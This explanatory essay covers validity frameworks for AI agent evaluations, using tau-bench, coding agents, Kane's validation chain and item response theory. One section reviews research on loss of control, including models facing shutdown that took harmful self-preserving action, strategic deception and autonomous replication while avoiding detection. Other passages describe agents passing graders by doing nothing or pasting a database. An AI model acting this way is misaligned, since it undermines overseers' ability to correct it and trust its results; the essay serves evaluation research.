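# Validity frameworks for AI evaluations, and how far they reach AI agents

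## What it means for an evaluation of an AI agent to be valid

An AI evaluation is a test meant to support a claim about an AI system, such as that it can repair software or that it is safe to release. The test yields a score, and validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of that score. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing, where researchers have long argued over what intelligence tests and school examinations measure. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, treats validity as a property of the inference drawn from a score, not of the test itself. The same benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

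Much of the recent work concerns agents. An agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, rather than returning one answer as a chatbot would. It works through a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and control loop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that scores on agent benchmarks now shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Most of those scores are based only on whether each attempt passed or failed.

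### One score, from construct to claim

The evaluation pipeline is the whole path from the property of interest to the final claim. The airline part of τ-bench (tau-bench), a customer-service benchmark that the company Sierra published in 2024, illustrates each stage.

The pipeline starts with a construct, the property that an evaluation is meant to measure. Here, the construct is the ability to act reliably as a customer service agent. The benchmark tests this ability with 50 airline tasks, each with a fictional passenger who has a request, a database of flights and bookings, and a document containing the airline's rules.

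In each run, a second language model, the simulated user, plays the passenger. The agent talks with this simulated user and uses tools to look up and change records. Suppose the passenger wants a different flight. The agent fetches the reservation and finds a basic-economy ticket, which nobody may modify under the airline's rules. It also sees that the passenger bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago, so it offers to cancel the booking and make a new one. The full record of messages, actions and observations in a run is called its trajectory.

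A grader marks the run as a pass or a fail. Graders can be rules, programs, models or people. Here, a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task's author marked as correct, and for a few tasks it checks the agent's replies for particular text.

Evaluators usually run each task several times and report a score named pass^k, which estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. For T tasks, with n_i runs of task i of which c_i succeed,

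pass^k = (1/T) × Σ_i [ C(c_i, k) / C(n_i, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With five runs per task and k = 5, a task adds to the score only if all five runs pass. The measure is severe: an agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would be expected to score about 59%, because 0.9 multiplied by itself five times is 0.59.

The claim comes last, and claims differ in how much they assume. "This agent passed 40% of these tasks five times out of five" assumes little beyond a working grader. "This agent is good at customer service" assumes more. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes tests of performance, which report how a system did on one set of tasks, from tests of capability, which are used to infer the unobserved quantity behind the results. A score of 80% may reflect skill or an easy test, and the percentage alone does not show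 which. "An airline can let this agent talk to its passengers" assumes more still. Kirgis and colleagues divide the path to that last claim into three inferences, each of which can fail while the others hold: from score to capability, from capability to usefulness in the real world, and from capability to safe deployment.

### The agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a failure of the first inference in this benchmark. Its developers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks impossible. For example, a passenger might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognise that the rules forbid it and refuse. Since a correct refusal leaves the bookings as they were, the grader passes any run on these tasks that ends with an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty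 replies therefore passes all of them and scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The GPT-4o agent's 35% may still reflect some competence. A competent agent also passes the impossible tasks, for the right reason, and the score does not distinguish its passes from those of the silent agent. However, the GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible tasks, since passing all of them would alone have given it 38%. It presumably failed them by making changes that it should have refused.

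When an agent passes a task by doing nothing, either the task or the grader could be at fault. Zhu and colleagues, who propose a checklist for agent benchmarks, define two conditions. Task validity holds when a task can be solved if and only if the agent has the intended capability, and outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Their introduction treats the do-nothing result as a failure of task validity, but their list of findings puts it under outcome validity. Both readings are defensible. If solving the task means leaving the bookings unchanged, the grader is right and the task is too easy. If solving it means telling the passenger that the change is against the rules, the task is fine and the grader has wrongly passed an agent that told the passenger nothing. The choice between these readings depends on how precisely the developers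 defined the construct, a step that comes before designing the task or the grader. The code repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* now has a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%.

The same benchmark also produced errors in the opposite direction. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs of 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They asked language models to judge whether runs had deserved a pass, then checked the tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's own policy, eight gave the simulated user ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise would occur even if the tasks were sound, because dropping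 tasks that nearly every agent fails raises the average, so the finding depends mainly on the manual check. The benchmark's entry on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, from an overlapping group of researchers, lists 24 tasks with known faults.

### Reliability is a different property

Reliability is the degree to which a score or ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement under comparable conditions. A grader can be reliable without being valid, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a test asks for the capital of France, and a program passes any reply that contains the word "Paris". The program always gives the same reply the same verdict, so repeating the grading would not reveal that it wrongly passes "The capital is Lyon, not Paris" and a reply that lists every capital in Europe.

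Graders of this sort exist in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that 2% of the τ-bench airline tasks are graded by matching text from the database, so an agent can pass them by pasting the entire database into its reply. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint by Gurram that compared a text-matching grader with two human annotators. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with each annotator was 0.049, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.835.

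A reliable score may still be worthless. Adding more graders does not help if they all see the same distorted evidence. In Caban's example, a panel scores conversations between an agent and an unrealistic simulated user, and the graders may agree on every case while judging the wrong thing. Truong and Koyejo compare such an instrument to a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg whoever steps on it. A valid score must still be reasonably reliable, because a scale whose readings jump about at random cannot track anyone's weight either.

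Repeating an agent evaluation can mean grading the same trajectory again or running the agent again. A grader can return the same verdict on a trajectory every time even if the agent behaves differently on each run. In most tests, evaluators want to average out variation between runs as noise. τ-bench treats consistency between runs as part of the construct, since an airline wants an agent that gets the refund right every time. Its pass^k metric therefore lowers the score of an agent that succeeds only occasionally.

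### The kinds of evidence

Testing theory sorts the evidence for validity into kinds, and the same few names recur throughout the literature on AI evaluation. Two of them involve a criterion, which is an outcome outside the test that its scores are supposed to predict or match. With the airline test as the example:

- *Content* evidence: the tasks cover the whole of customer service and not only the parts that a program can easily grade.
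- *Concurrent criterion* evidence: scores agree with a trusted measure available now, such as expert ratings of the same conversations.
- *Predictive criterion* evidence: scores forecast a later outcome, such as how many real passengers get their problem solved.
- *Convergent* evidence: agents that do well here also do well on other tests of customer service.
- *Discriminant* evidence: scores follow those other tests more closely than they follow tests of something else, such as recall of facts.
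- *External* evidence: the result holds under other conditions, with different passengers, languages or airlines.
- *Consequential* evidence: the effects of using the score are acceptable, so that developers do not, for example, train for the test and neglect the service.

These kinds of evidence differ in strength and in how hard they are to obtain. Content evidence comes from experts who compare the tasks with a definition of the construct. Truong and Koyejo say benchmark developers often skip this step. They rate criterion evidence among the most compelling kinds, but note that it requires a trustworthy measure of the property, and anyone who already had one would hardly need the benchmark. Consequential evidence is the most disputed kind, because it extends validity beyond measurement into ethics and policy. Burden would put prediction first, because he thinks people evaluate a system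 to anticipate how it will behave later. In his view, a test that does not help with this has missed its purpose, however well it does in other respects.

### What changes when the test-taker is an agent

A question-answering test gives a model a fixed question and compares one reply with an answer key. An agent test adds a scaffold, tools, an environment that the agent can alter, many steps that depend on one another, a grader that inspects the environment's final state, and sometimes a simulated user.

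An agent's score could describe the model alone or the model together with its scaffold. In testing, the thing a score describes is called the object of measurement. Truong and Koyejo count the model and scaffold together as the test-taker, because the scaffold's search strategy, use of tools and recovery from errors contribute substantially to the result. A ranking of models may then be partly a ranking of scaffolds. A scaffold can also corrupt a score. In December 2025 the maintainers of the Princeton leaderboard withdrew a set of airline results because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test, as they explain on the page *TAU-bench Airline*. How an error is classified can also depend on the object of measurement. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack test cut short by a limit on how much text the agent may process. The limit distorts the measurement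 if the claim is about the agent's general skill at such attacks. If the claim is about this model with this scaffold and text limit, the measurement is sound, but the result may not hold for anyone with a higher limit.

An agent's steps depend on one another because it uses tools to act in an environment that can change. In a question-answering test, the model's answer to the fourth question does not affect the fifth, whereas an airline agent that cancels a booking in its second step changes the database it reads in its third. Runs vary in length from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents that work for longer carry more forward from their earlier actions, and that their errors can compound. It is an account of a workshop that the Brookings Institution and Carnegie Mellon University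 held in October 2025.

When a benchmark uses a language model to simulate the user, that model becomes part of the instrument that measures the agent. The benchmark's developers decide how hard the simulated user pushes, and their choice matters. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 airline tasks in which the simulated passenger presses the agent to break policy, and counted how often the agent gave in. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. Thirteen tasks, judged by a language model, are weak evidence for a precise ratio, but they are enough to show that agents with equal scores can differ in a way that an airline would care about.

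Grading only the final state ignores how the agent reached it. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project's code, and an agent can pass despite having taken a dangerous step along the way.

Tabassi and colleagues list several problems that agent tests inherited from tests of language models, including test material leaking into training data and developers optimising for the benchmark. They regard three other problems as distinctive to agent tests, or at least much worse in them: inconsistent behaviour from run to run, sensitivity to the setting, and the weak link between a contained test and real-world work.

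### Whether agents need a theory of their own

Researchers disagree about how much of testing theory still applies after these changes. Caban opens his August 2026 paper by claiming that no formal framework had characterised how validity degrades across the stages of agent evaluation. He proposes one in which the losses at successive stages multiply, and describes it as a heuristic bound rather than a proved theorem. Tabassi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think evaluators of agents should adapt the methods that psychology, medicine and political science have long used to measure complex and abstract things, instead of reinventing measurement theory. On that view, most of the theory already exists, but evidence is lacking because few people have done the studies the theory calls for.

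The two positions are closer than they sound. Caban's claim is about how faults at separate stages add up. It is narrower than the claim that no framework covers agents, which would be hard to defend after the work of Zhu and colleagues in 2025 and of Kirgis and colleagues in May 2026. On the other side, the Brookings account describes methods for testing agents over long periods as largely unexplored, and Truong and Koyejo, who apply standard testing theory to AI throughout their book, list agent evaluation among its open challenges. The two sides disagree about whether evaluators can use any existing theory to work out how much of the final claim still holds when there is a known fault in the tasks, the simulated user or the grader.

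Five approaches offer some answer to what makes an evaluation valid. The argument-based approach requires anyone who makes a claim from a score to set out each step from the score to the claim and give evidence for it. Latent-ability models assume that an unobserved quantity causes differences in scores, so validity depends on whether the score responds to that quantity. Generalisability theory estimates how far a result would hold under different conditions, such as another task, scaffold or run, by dividing the variation in scores among those conditions. The approach behind Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist sets conditions that the tasks, environment and grader must meet. Models of error along the evaluation pipeline, such as Caban's, quantify the validity of each stage and combine the values into a limit on the validity of the whole pipeline.

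## Validity as an argument from score to claim

The argument-based approach rests on the view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test. Truong and Koyejo share this view. The case for it is strong, even though people often call benchmarks themselves valid or invalid.

### Why a test cannot be valid in itself

The same test score can be reasonable evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, so validity is not a property of the test itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The paper considers an AI system that solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. This result is reasonable evidence that the system can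 also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is weak evidence that the system has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning, because such reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal little about those.

The meaning of a score can also change while the test stays the same. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that models do much worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions have leaked into training data. A high score that once indicated skill at such problems may now partly reflect memorisation.

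The claim determines what counts as an error. If a text limit cuts a cyberattack test short, the limit causes error if the claim is about the agent's general skill, but it is part of what the evaluator wants to measure if the claim is about the agent's performance under that limit.

The main professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse the argument-based view, but some theorists hold instead that a test is valid if a real property causes its scores.

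### From Messick to Kane

Three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the leading guidance on testing in the United States. As Shepard (2016) reports in *Evaluating test validity*, the *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Each intended interpretation needs its own validation, so the *Standards* treat the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. A company that uses a score both to describe an agent's present skill and to predict its future work needs evidence for each interpretation.

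This position owes much to Samuel Messick. Earlier testers had treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate types, so a developer could show whichever was easiest. In the late 1980s Messick argued that all three are evidence about what the score means and so belong under construct validity. Scores can lose their meaning in two ways. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a coding test does if it includes bug fixes but no software upgrades. Scores can also depend on something outside the construct, as when an agent repairs the code but fails because it formatted its answer wrongly. Messick also argued that the consequences of using a test bear on its validity.

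Messick's unified view implies that any kind of evidence might matter, so it gives evaluators little help deciding where to start or stop. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence much better than it explained which kind a particular case needs. He proposed using the claim to determine what evidence is needed. In Kane's fuller account, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the evaluator writes down every inference and assumption that leads from the test responses to the claim. Validation then means checking whether this argument is coherent and complete, and whether its steps are plausible. More ambitious claims need longer arguments and more evidence.

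Kane's chain usually has four inferences:

- *Scoring* goes from what the test-taker did to a score.
- *Generalisation* goes from that score to the score expected across all similar tasks and conditions.
- *Extrapolation* goes from expected test performance to performance in the real setting.
- *Decision* goes from real performance to an action, such as deploying the agent.

The claim fails if any of these inferences fails, so excellent evidence about the grader cannot make up for a lack of evidence about the real setting.

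### An agent that maintains a code base

Suppose a software company wants to claim that "this agent can maintain our code base". It selects 60 past issues from its records and, for each one, restores the code to its state before engineers fixed the issue. The agent attempts each issue once, and automated tests grade the result. The agent passes 45 of the 60, or 75%.

For the scoring inference, the company needs evidence that a pass means the agent solved the issue. Engineers could read a sample of passing and failing changes and compare their own verdicts with the grader's. They would look for passes in which the agent wrote code that works only for the tested cases, and for failures in which it wrote a correct fix that the tests rejected. Maintenance makes this harder because automated tests check how the code behaves today. A change can pass every test and still leave the code so tangled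 that the next change takes twice as long.

Generalisation requires the 60 issues to represent the rest. If the company drew them at random, simple sampling theory puts the agent's pass rate on similar issues between roughly 64% and 86%, with 95% confidence. If it chose issues that already had good automated tests, that range may be misleading. The result applies to this model in this scaffold, and the company would have to repeat some runs after changing the model or the scaffold. Generalising from long runs is harder, because six months of continuous maintenance gives only one observation, compared with 60 from the short runs on restored code. The long run may contain thousands of steps, but they depend on one another. To learn how often the agent gets through six months without serious trouble, the company would need many six-month runs, and the model might be out of date before they finished.

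Extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Maintaining code includes deciding which bug reports matter, asking users what they meant and refusing bad requests, none of which the 60 issues test. The company could run a trial on live work, count how many of the agent's changes engineers accept, and check how many still work three months later. More fundamentally, the test restores the code before every issue, so the agent always works on code that people wrote. On the job, it would soon be building on its own earlier changes. If 2% of its accepted changes contain a hidden fault and the faults are independent, the chance that 100 changes contain none is about 13%. The faults may not be independent, since a poor design choice in the first week could make later mistakes more likely. More runs of the same test would not reveal this, because restoring the code removes the agent's earlier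 changes.

Even if the agent performs as well as the company hopes, the decision to deploy it depends on the consequences of its failures. A 75% success rate may be acceptable if an engineer reviews every change, but not if changes go straight to customers. The company would need to know how severe the failures are, how long review takes, and whether reviewers still catch mistakes after reviewing hundreds of changes.

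If the grader is sound, the data support the narrower claim that the agent can fix most issues like these in code that engineers wrote.

### Defining the concept before building the test

The company's argument took for granted that everybody knows what "maintain" means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start one step earlier. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind that social scientists face with concepts such as democracy, which people define in different ways. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

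- The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, which states what observable things count towards it.
- The *measurement instruments* are the procedures that produce values, such as graders, instructions for human raters and rules for combining scores.
- The *measurements* are the values themselves.

Evaluators move down the levels by defining the concept, building the instruments and applying them. They then use the results to question the earlier steps.

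Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, then lists linguistic patterns that demean them, such as comparing people to animals. Raters count each pattern in a system's outputs, and the counts add up to a score. A disabled person might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a dispute about the definition. If an auditor instead found a bug that drops one pattern from the total, the fault would be in the instrument. Separating the definition from the instrument lets people who could never audit the code help debate the definition.

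According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. If the airline test had explicitly defined how to handle an impossible request before anyone wrote a grader, that definition would have settled whether the silent agent deserved its passes.

The framework offers seven ways to question a measurement. Five use the familiar content, convergent, discriminant, predictive and consequential evidence. The other two are *face validity*, whether the definition and instrument look reasonable to informed people, and *hypothesis validity*, whether the measurements reproduce something already known. A simple hypothesis would be that the coding agent fails more often on issues that took engineers longer to fix. If it did not, the company would have reason to recheck its definition or grader.

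### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues propose a more selective method. They ask whether a claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a set of questions, or about a construct, such as reasoning. They also ask whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about or something else. The answers determine which evidence matters most. Their worked example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

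| Type of claim | Example based on GPQA accuracy | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| About what the evaluator measured | The system answers such multiple-choice questions accurately | Content, plus external evidence if the setting differs |
| About another measurable outcome | The system answers scientific questions in general accurately | Content, external and criterion |
| About another outcome, by way of a construct | The system diagnoses patients accurately because it reasons well about science | Content and external, plus evidence about each construct and how they are related |
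| About a construct | The system can reason | All five kinds, above all construct evidence |

GPQA supports the claim about multiple-choice questions fairly well. Experts wrote the questions, and experts score better on them than non-experts, although some topics may be missing. The claim about scientific questions in general would need a comparison with, for example, real graduate examinations, and the GPQA paper has no evidence that scores predict later performance. Evidence for the claim about reasoning is weaker still. Nobody had shown that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning, or that they reflect reasoning rather than memorised facts. Salaudeen and colleagues note that researchers also lack an agreed nomological network, psychologists' term for a map of how constructs relate to one another and to observable results, for AI. Without one, inferring medical reasoning from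 scientific reasoning is largely guesswork.

Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues do not place every kind of evidence under construct validity, a position they take from the measurement specialists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. If olympiad scores reliably predict results in college algebra, people may use them for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what the olympiad measures. Similarly, the software company would not have to settle what programming skill is if its test predicted how many of the agent's changes would survive. But without an explanation for why the test predicted this, the company would not know whether it would still do so with a new model or scaffold.

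The two frameworks also differ in where the work should begin. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to define the concept and then build an instrument for it. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow people to start with an existing benchmark and ask what claims it can support. That is more practical, because the people who make claims about AI systems often did not build the tests.

### What the developers of 445 benchmarks reported

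Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers supply the parts of such an argument. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search for language model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

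Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with many possible meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% were scored at least partly by exact matching against a correct answer. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most left the generalisation inference without numerical support. Support for extrapolation was also uncommon, with 31.2% of papers comparing their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Some evidence that the benchmark measured its construct appeared in 53.4%, though this could be as weak as an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

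These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently coded 46 of the papers reached only moderate agreement, with a chance-corrected average of 0.524. The review also stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it describes the field's general habits better than it describes current agent tests.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers:

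1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Build a representative set of tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of reused data.
5. Prepare for test material leaking into training data.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

If a benchmark reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators, the numbers in them were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so its scores may not predict performance on larger numbers. Error analysis can also test validity. If most failures on a supposed reasoning test come from misread instructions and few from poor reasoning, the test is measuring something other than reasoning.

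### Applying the approach to agents

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to tests of agents and the models behind them. It defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (an agent's ability to make and maintain copies of itself).

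Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs. Three authors rated each pair's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". They settled disagreements by majority vote, then applied fixed rules to the ratings. Any "insufficient" rating made the evidence speculative. If there were none, two or more "reasonable" ratings made the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found against it. Fewer than two made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the property.

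Uuk and colleagues left out two of the framework's five kinds of validity. They dropped consequential validity because they were judging claims about AI systems, not the social effects of evaluations, and that choice is easy to defend. They dropped criterion validity because no established gold-standard measure exists for properties such as situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. This second omission matters more, because a trusted outside measure would be some of the best support for extrapolating from a test to the world. None of the studies has such a measure, and without a rating for criterion validity, the scheme reflects that gap only indirectly, through external validity.

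No study earned a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Six of the eight properties, including strategic deception, were rated weakly plausible, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it gave conflicting evidence, and neither showed an agent replicating over a sustained period without human help, against realistic obstacles such as obtaining computing power and avoiding detection. An agent may be able to complete each component task but still fail to combine them.

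The ratings for self-preservation show a different weakness. In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in scenarios where they faced shutdown. Uuk and colleagues observe that harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so a model that chose it may just have been solving the problem it was given. They also suggest that strong external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, because researchers cannot responsibly recreate the real conditions.

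The raters were not very consistent. All three agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and Fleiss' kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure of agreement, was only 0.24. Kappa was low partly because 78.7% of all ratings were "proceed with caution". Pairs of raters agreed about 73% of the time, but with ratings so lopsided they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. Gwet's AC1, which is designed for lopsided ratings, was 0.67. Whichever measure is used, a scale on which most ratings fall in the middle does little to separate good studies from poor ones. The raters had also seen some of the same AI-generated comments on the studies, which may have raised their agreement.

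To assess agents, Uuk and colleagues needed a scoring scheme and rules for combining the scores, but no new kind of validity. This counts against the claim that no existing framework covers agents. They classified the difficulties of long tasks and artificial settings under content and external validity, and rated them "caution". The framework gave no estimate of how much any of these difficulties weakened the claim drawn from the scores.

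### Objections to the approach

One complaint about this approach is that it yields no number. A company choosing between two agents gets a list of inferences with some evidence for each, and Wallach and colleagues concede that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough. Defenders can reply that separate links do yield numbers, such as the range of 64% to 86% for the coding agent, and that one overall figure would hide which link was weak. Uuk and colleagues' work supports this reply. When they varied the strictness of their ratings, their judgement of situational awareness moved from highly implausible to weakly plausible, and a more precise number would not have made that judgement firmer. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend fixing the acceptable risk in advance and demanding stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater. This makes decisions more disciplined, but two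 careful evaluators can still read the same argument and disagree about deployment, and they have no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

Critics also worry that validation will turn into a checklist. Bean and colleagues published their recommendations as a checklist, and developers under pressure may tick the boxes without thinking about the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues insist that "Validity is not a checklist; it is a process." When Bean and colleagues applied their recommendations to GSM8K, for example, they concluded that it is generally valid for claims about grade-school maths questions but less clearly valid for claims about logical reasoning. A list of the benchmark's features could not have distinguished those two claims. Kane's method can, but it is demanding, and NCIEA, an American testing organisation, warns in *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* that its complexity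 can discourage people from doing validity studies at all. A checklist is a sensible compromise at the design stage, particularly if developers explain each item they skip, as Bean and colleagues ask.

The most serious objection is that evaluators can narrow the claim until it fits the data. Salaudeen and colleagues allow narrower claims from imperfect tests. The software company could claim only that "the agent passed 45 of our 60 issues", which is true and almost useless, while its managers go on believing that the agent can maintain the code. But Kane's argument covers the use of a score as well as its stated meaning. If the managers hand over the code base because of the test, the company has to defend the broad claim, even if it reported only the narrow one. In practice this safeguard is weak. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* notes that discussion of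 validity has concentrated on the interpretations and uses that test developers intend, and a benchmark's developers cannot control what others later conclude from its scores. Evaluators could make the narrowing easier to spot by publishing their claim before they run the test, so that readers could compare it with the final claim.

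## Validity as a latent ability that causes the score

Latent-ability models start from an explanation of how a score came about. The explanation is an equation, called a measurement model, that describes how ability and task difficulty together produce passes and failures. Kane's argument does not require this explanation. The software company could defend its claim about maintenance without knowing why its agent fixed one issue and failed another.

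### The case for a measurement model

An agent that passes 60% of one set of tasks may be better than an agent that passes 80% of an easier set. Burden notes that an estimate of capability, unlike a pass rate, should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes.

Raw scores may not be comparable even within a single benchmark. Truong and Koyejo describe LiveCodeBench, which grew over time to 1,055 programming problems. Older models attempted only 713 or 880 of them, so the raw percentages come from different tests. A measurement model can place all the AI models on one scale because it estimates how hard each problem is.

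Evaluators can also check a measurement model against the data. If a single ability lies behind the scores, every agent should do best on the tasks that other agents find easy. The silent agent in the airline test passed all 19 impossible tasks and none of the other 31. That pattern is unlikely at any level of a single ability, unless the impossible tasks were also the easiest for the other agents. Fitting such a model would therefore have given evaluators a reason to inspect the silent agent's runs, which its score of 38% did not.

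### A network of laws or a single cause

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl asked how to validate a test of something like anxiety, for which no trusted criterion exists. They proposed defining the construct by its place in a set of laws, which they called a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI research lacks this kind of network. For skill at repairing software, the laws might be that agents with more of it do well on other repair benchmarks, that extra training on code increases it, and that it has little to do with recall of history. Each law yields a prediction, and researchers gain confidence in both the test and the theory as the predictions come true. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the study may be at fault.

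Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a stricter view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because warmth makes mercury expand. Correlation is not enough, so a language model's release date is not a valid test of coding ability even though it predicts scores on coding tests fairly well. On this view, validity is a property of the test, which contradicts the *Standards*, where validity is tied to an interpretation. Nor does a test's validity depend on whether anyone has evidence for it.

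The strict view gives evaluators a definite thing to look for, but it requires the attribute to be real. Burden discusses this worry as reification, the mistake of treating an abstract idea as a concrete thing. He replies that science relies on unobserved constructs such as gravity, and that they are legitimate if people share an understanding of them and have validated them. This would probably satisfy Cronbach and Meehl, but it would not satisfy Borsboom and colleagues, because a useful construct might still refer to nothing. "Customer service ability" could just be a name for a bundle of separate skills, such as reading policies, searching databases and resisting pressure. Two agents in the airline test had about the same score but gave in to pushy passengers at very different rates, which suggests that a single quantity does not describe them well.

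### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, is a family of measurement models for passes and failures. The simplest is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. An agent with ability 1 passes a task of difficulty 0 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and a task of difficulty 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^1) = 0.27. An agent with ability 0 passes the same two tasks with probabilities 0.50 and 0.12. On both tasks, the extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7. Using the model therefore means assuming that one agent's advantage over another, measured as a ratio of odds, is the same on every task.

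The two-parameter model relaxes this assumption by giving each task a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the task separates weak agents from strong ones:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 2, the agent with ability 1 passes the two tasks with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If a is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. A negative a means that stronger agents fail more often, which usually points to a fault in the task. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar signal to find faulty airline tasks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes three statistics for flagging suspect items. One is the correlation between an item's results and the total score, but the paper notes that an item with a low correlation may be sound and draw on a different ability.

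Software fits these models by searching for the abilities and difficulties that best account for the observed results. These numbers have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. An ability of 1 therefore means nothing by itself. *BRIDGE* (2026) deals with this by tying the difficulty scale to the time people need for each task.

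When every agent attempts the same tasks equally often, a Rasch model ranks the agents in the same order as their pass rates. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive security work, fitted one to 11 agents that had each attempted the same 250 tasks four times. The ranking could not change, but the model placed agents and tasks on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) were harder than the strongest agent's ability, so the benchmark still had room to measure stronger agents. The two-parameter model can change a ranking, because it gives more weight to passes on more discriminating tasks.

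### Factor models

Factor models do a similar job for numerical scores, such as results on whole benchmarks. They treat each score as a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus an error:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores, f is the model's values on the factors, L is the table of weights, called loadings, and e is the part of each score that the factors do not explain.

Suppose two coding benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor, and a history quiz has a loading of 0.3. If all scores are standardised, the two coding benchmarks should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the quiz should correlate with them at 0.27 and 0.24. The high correlation between the coding benchmarks is convergent evidence, and their low correlations with the quiz are discriminant evidence. If the quiz also had a loading of 0.8, the factor would be something broader than coding.

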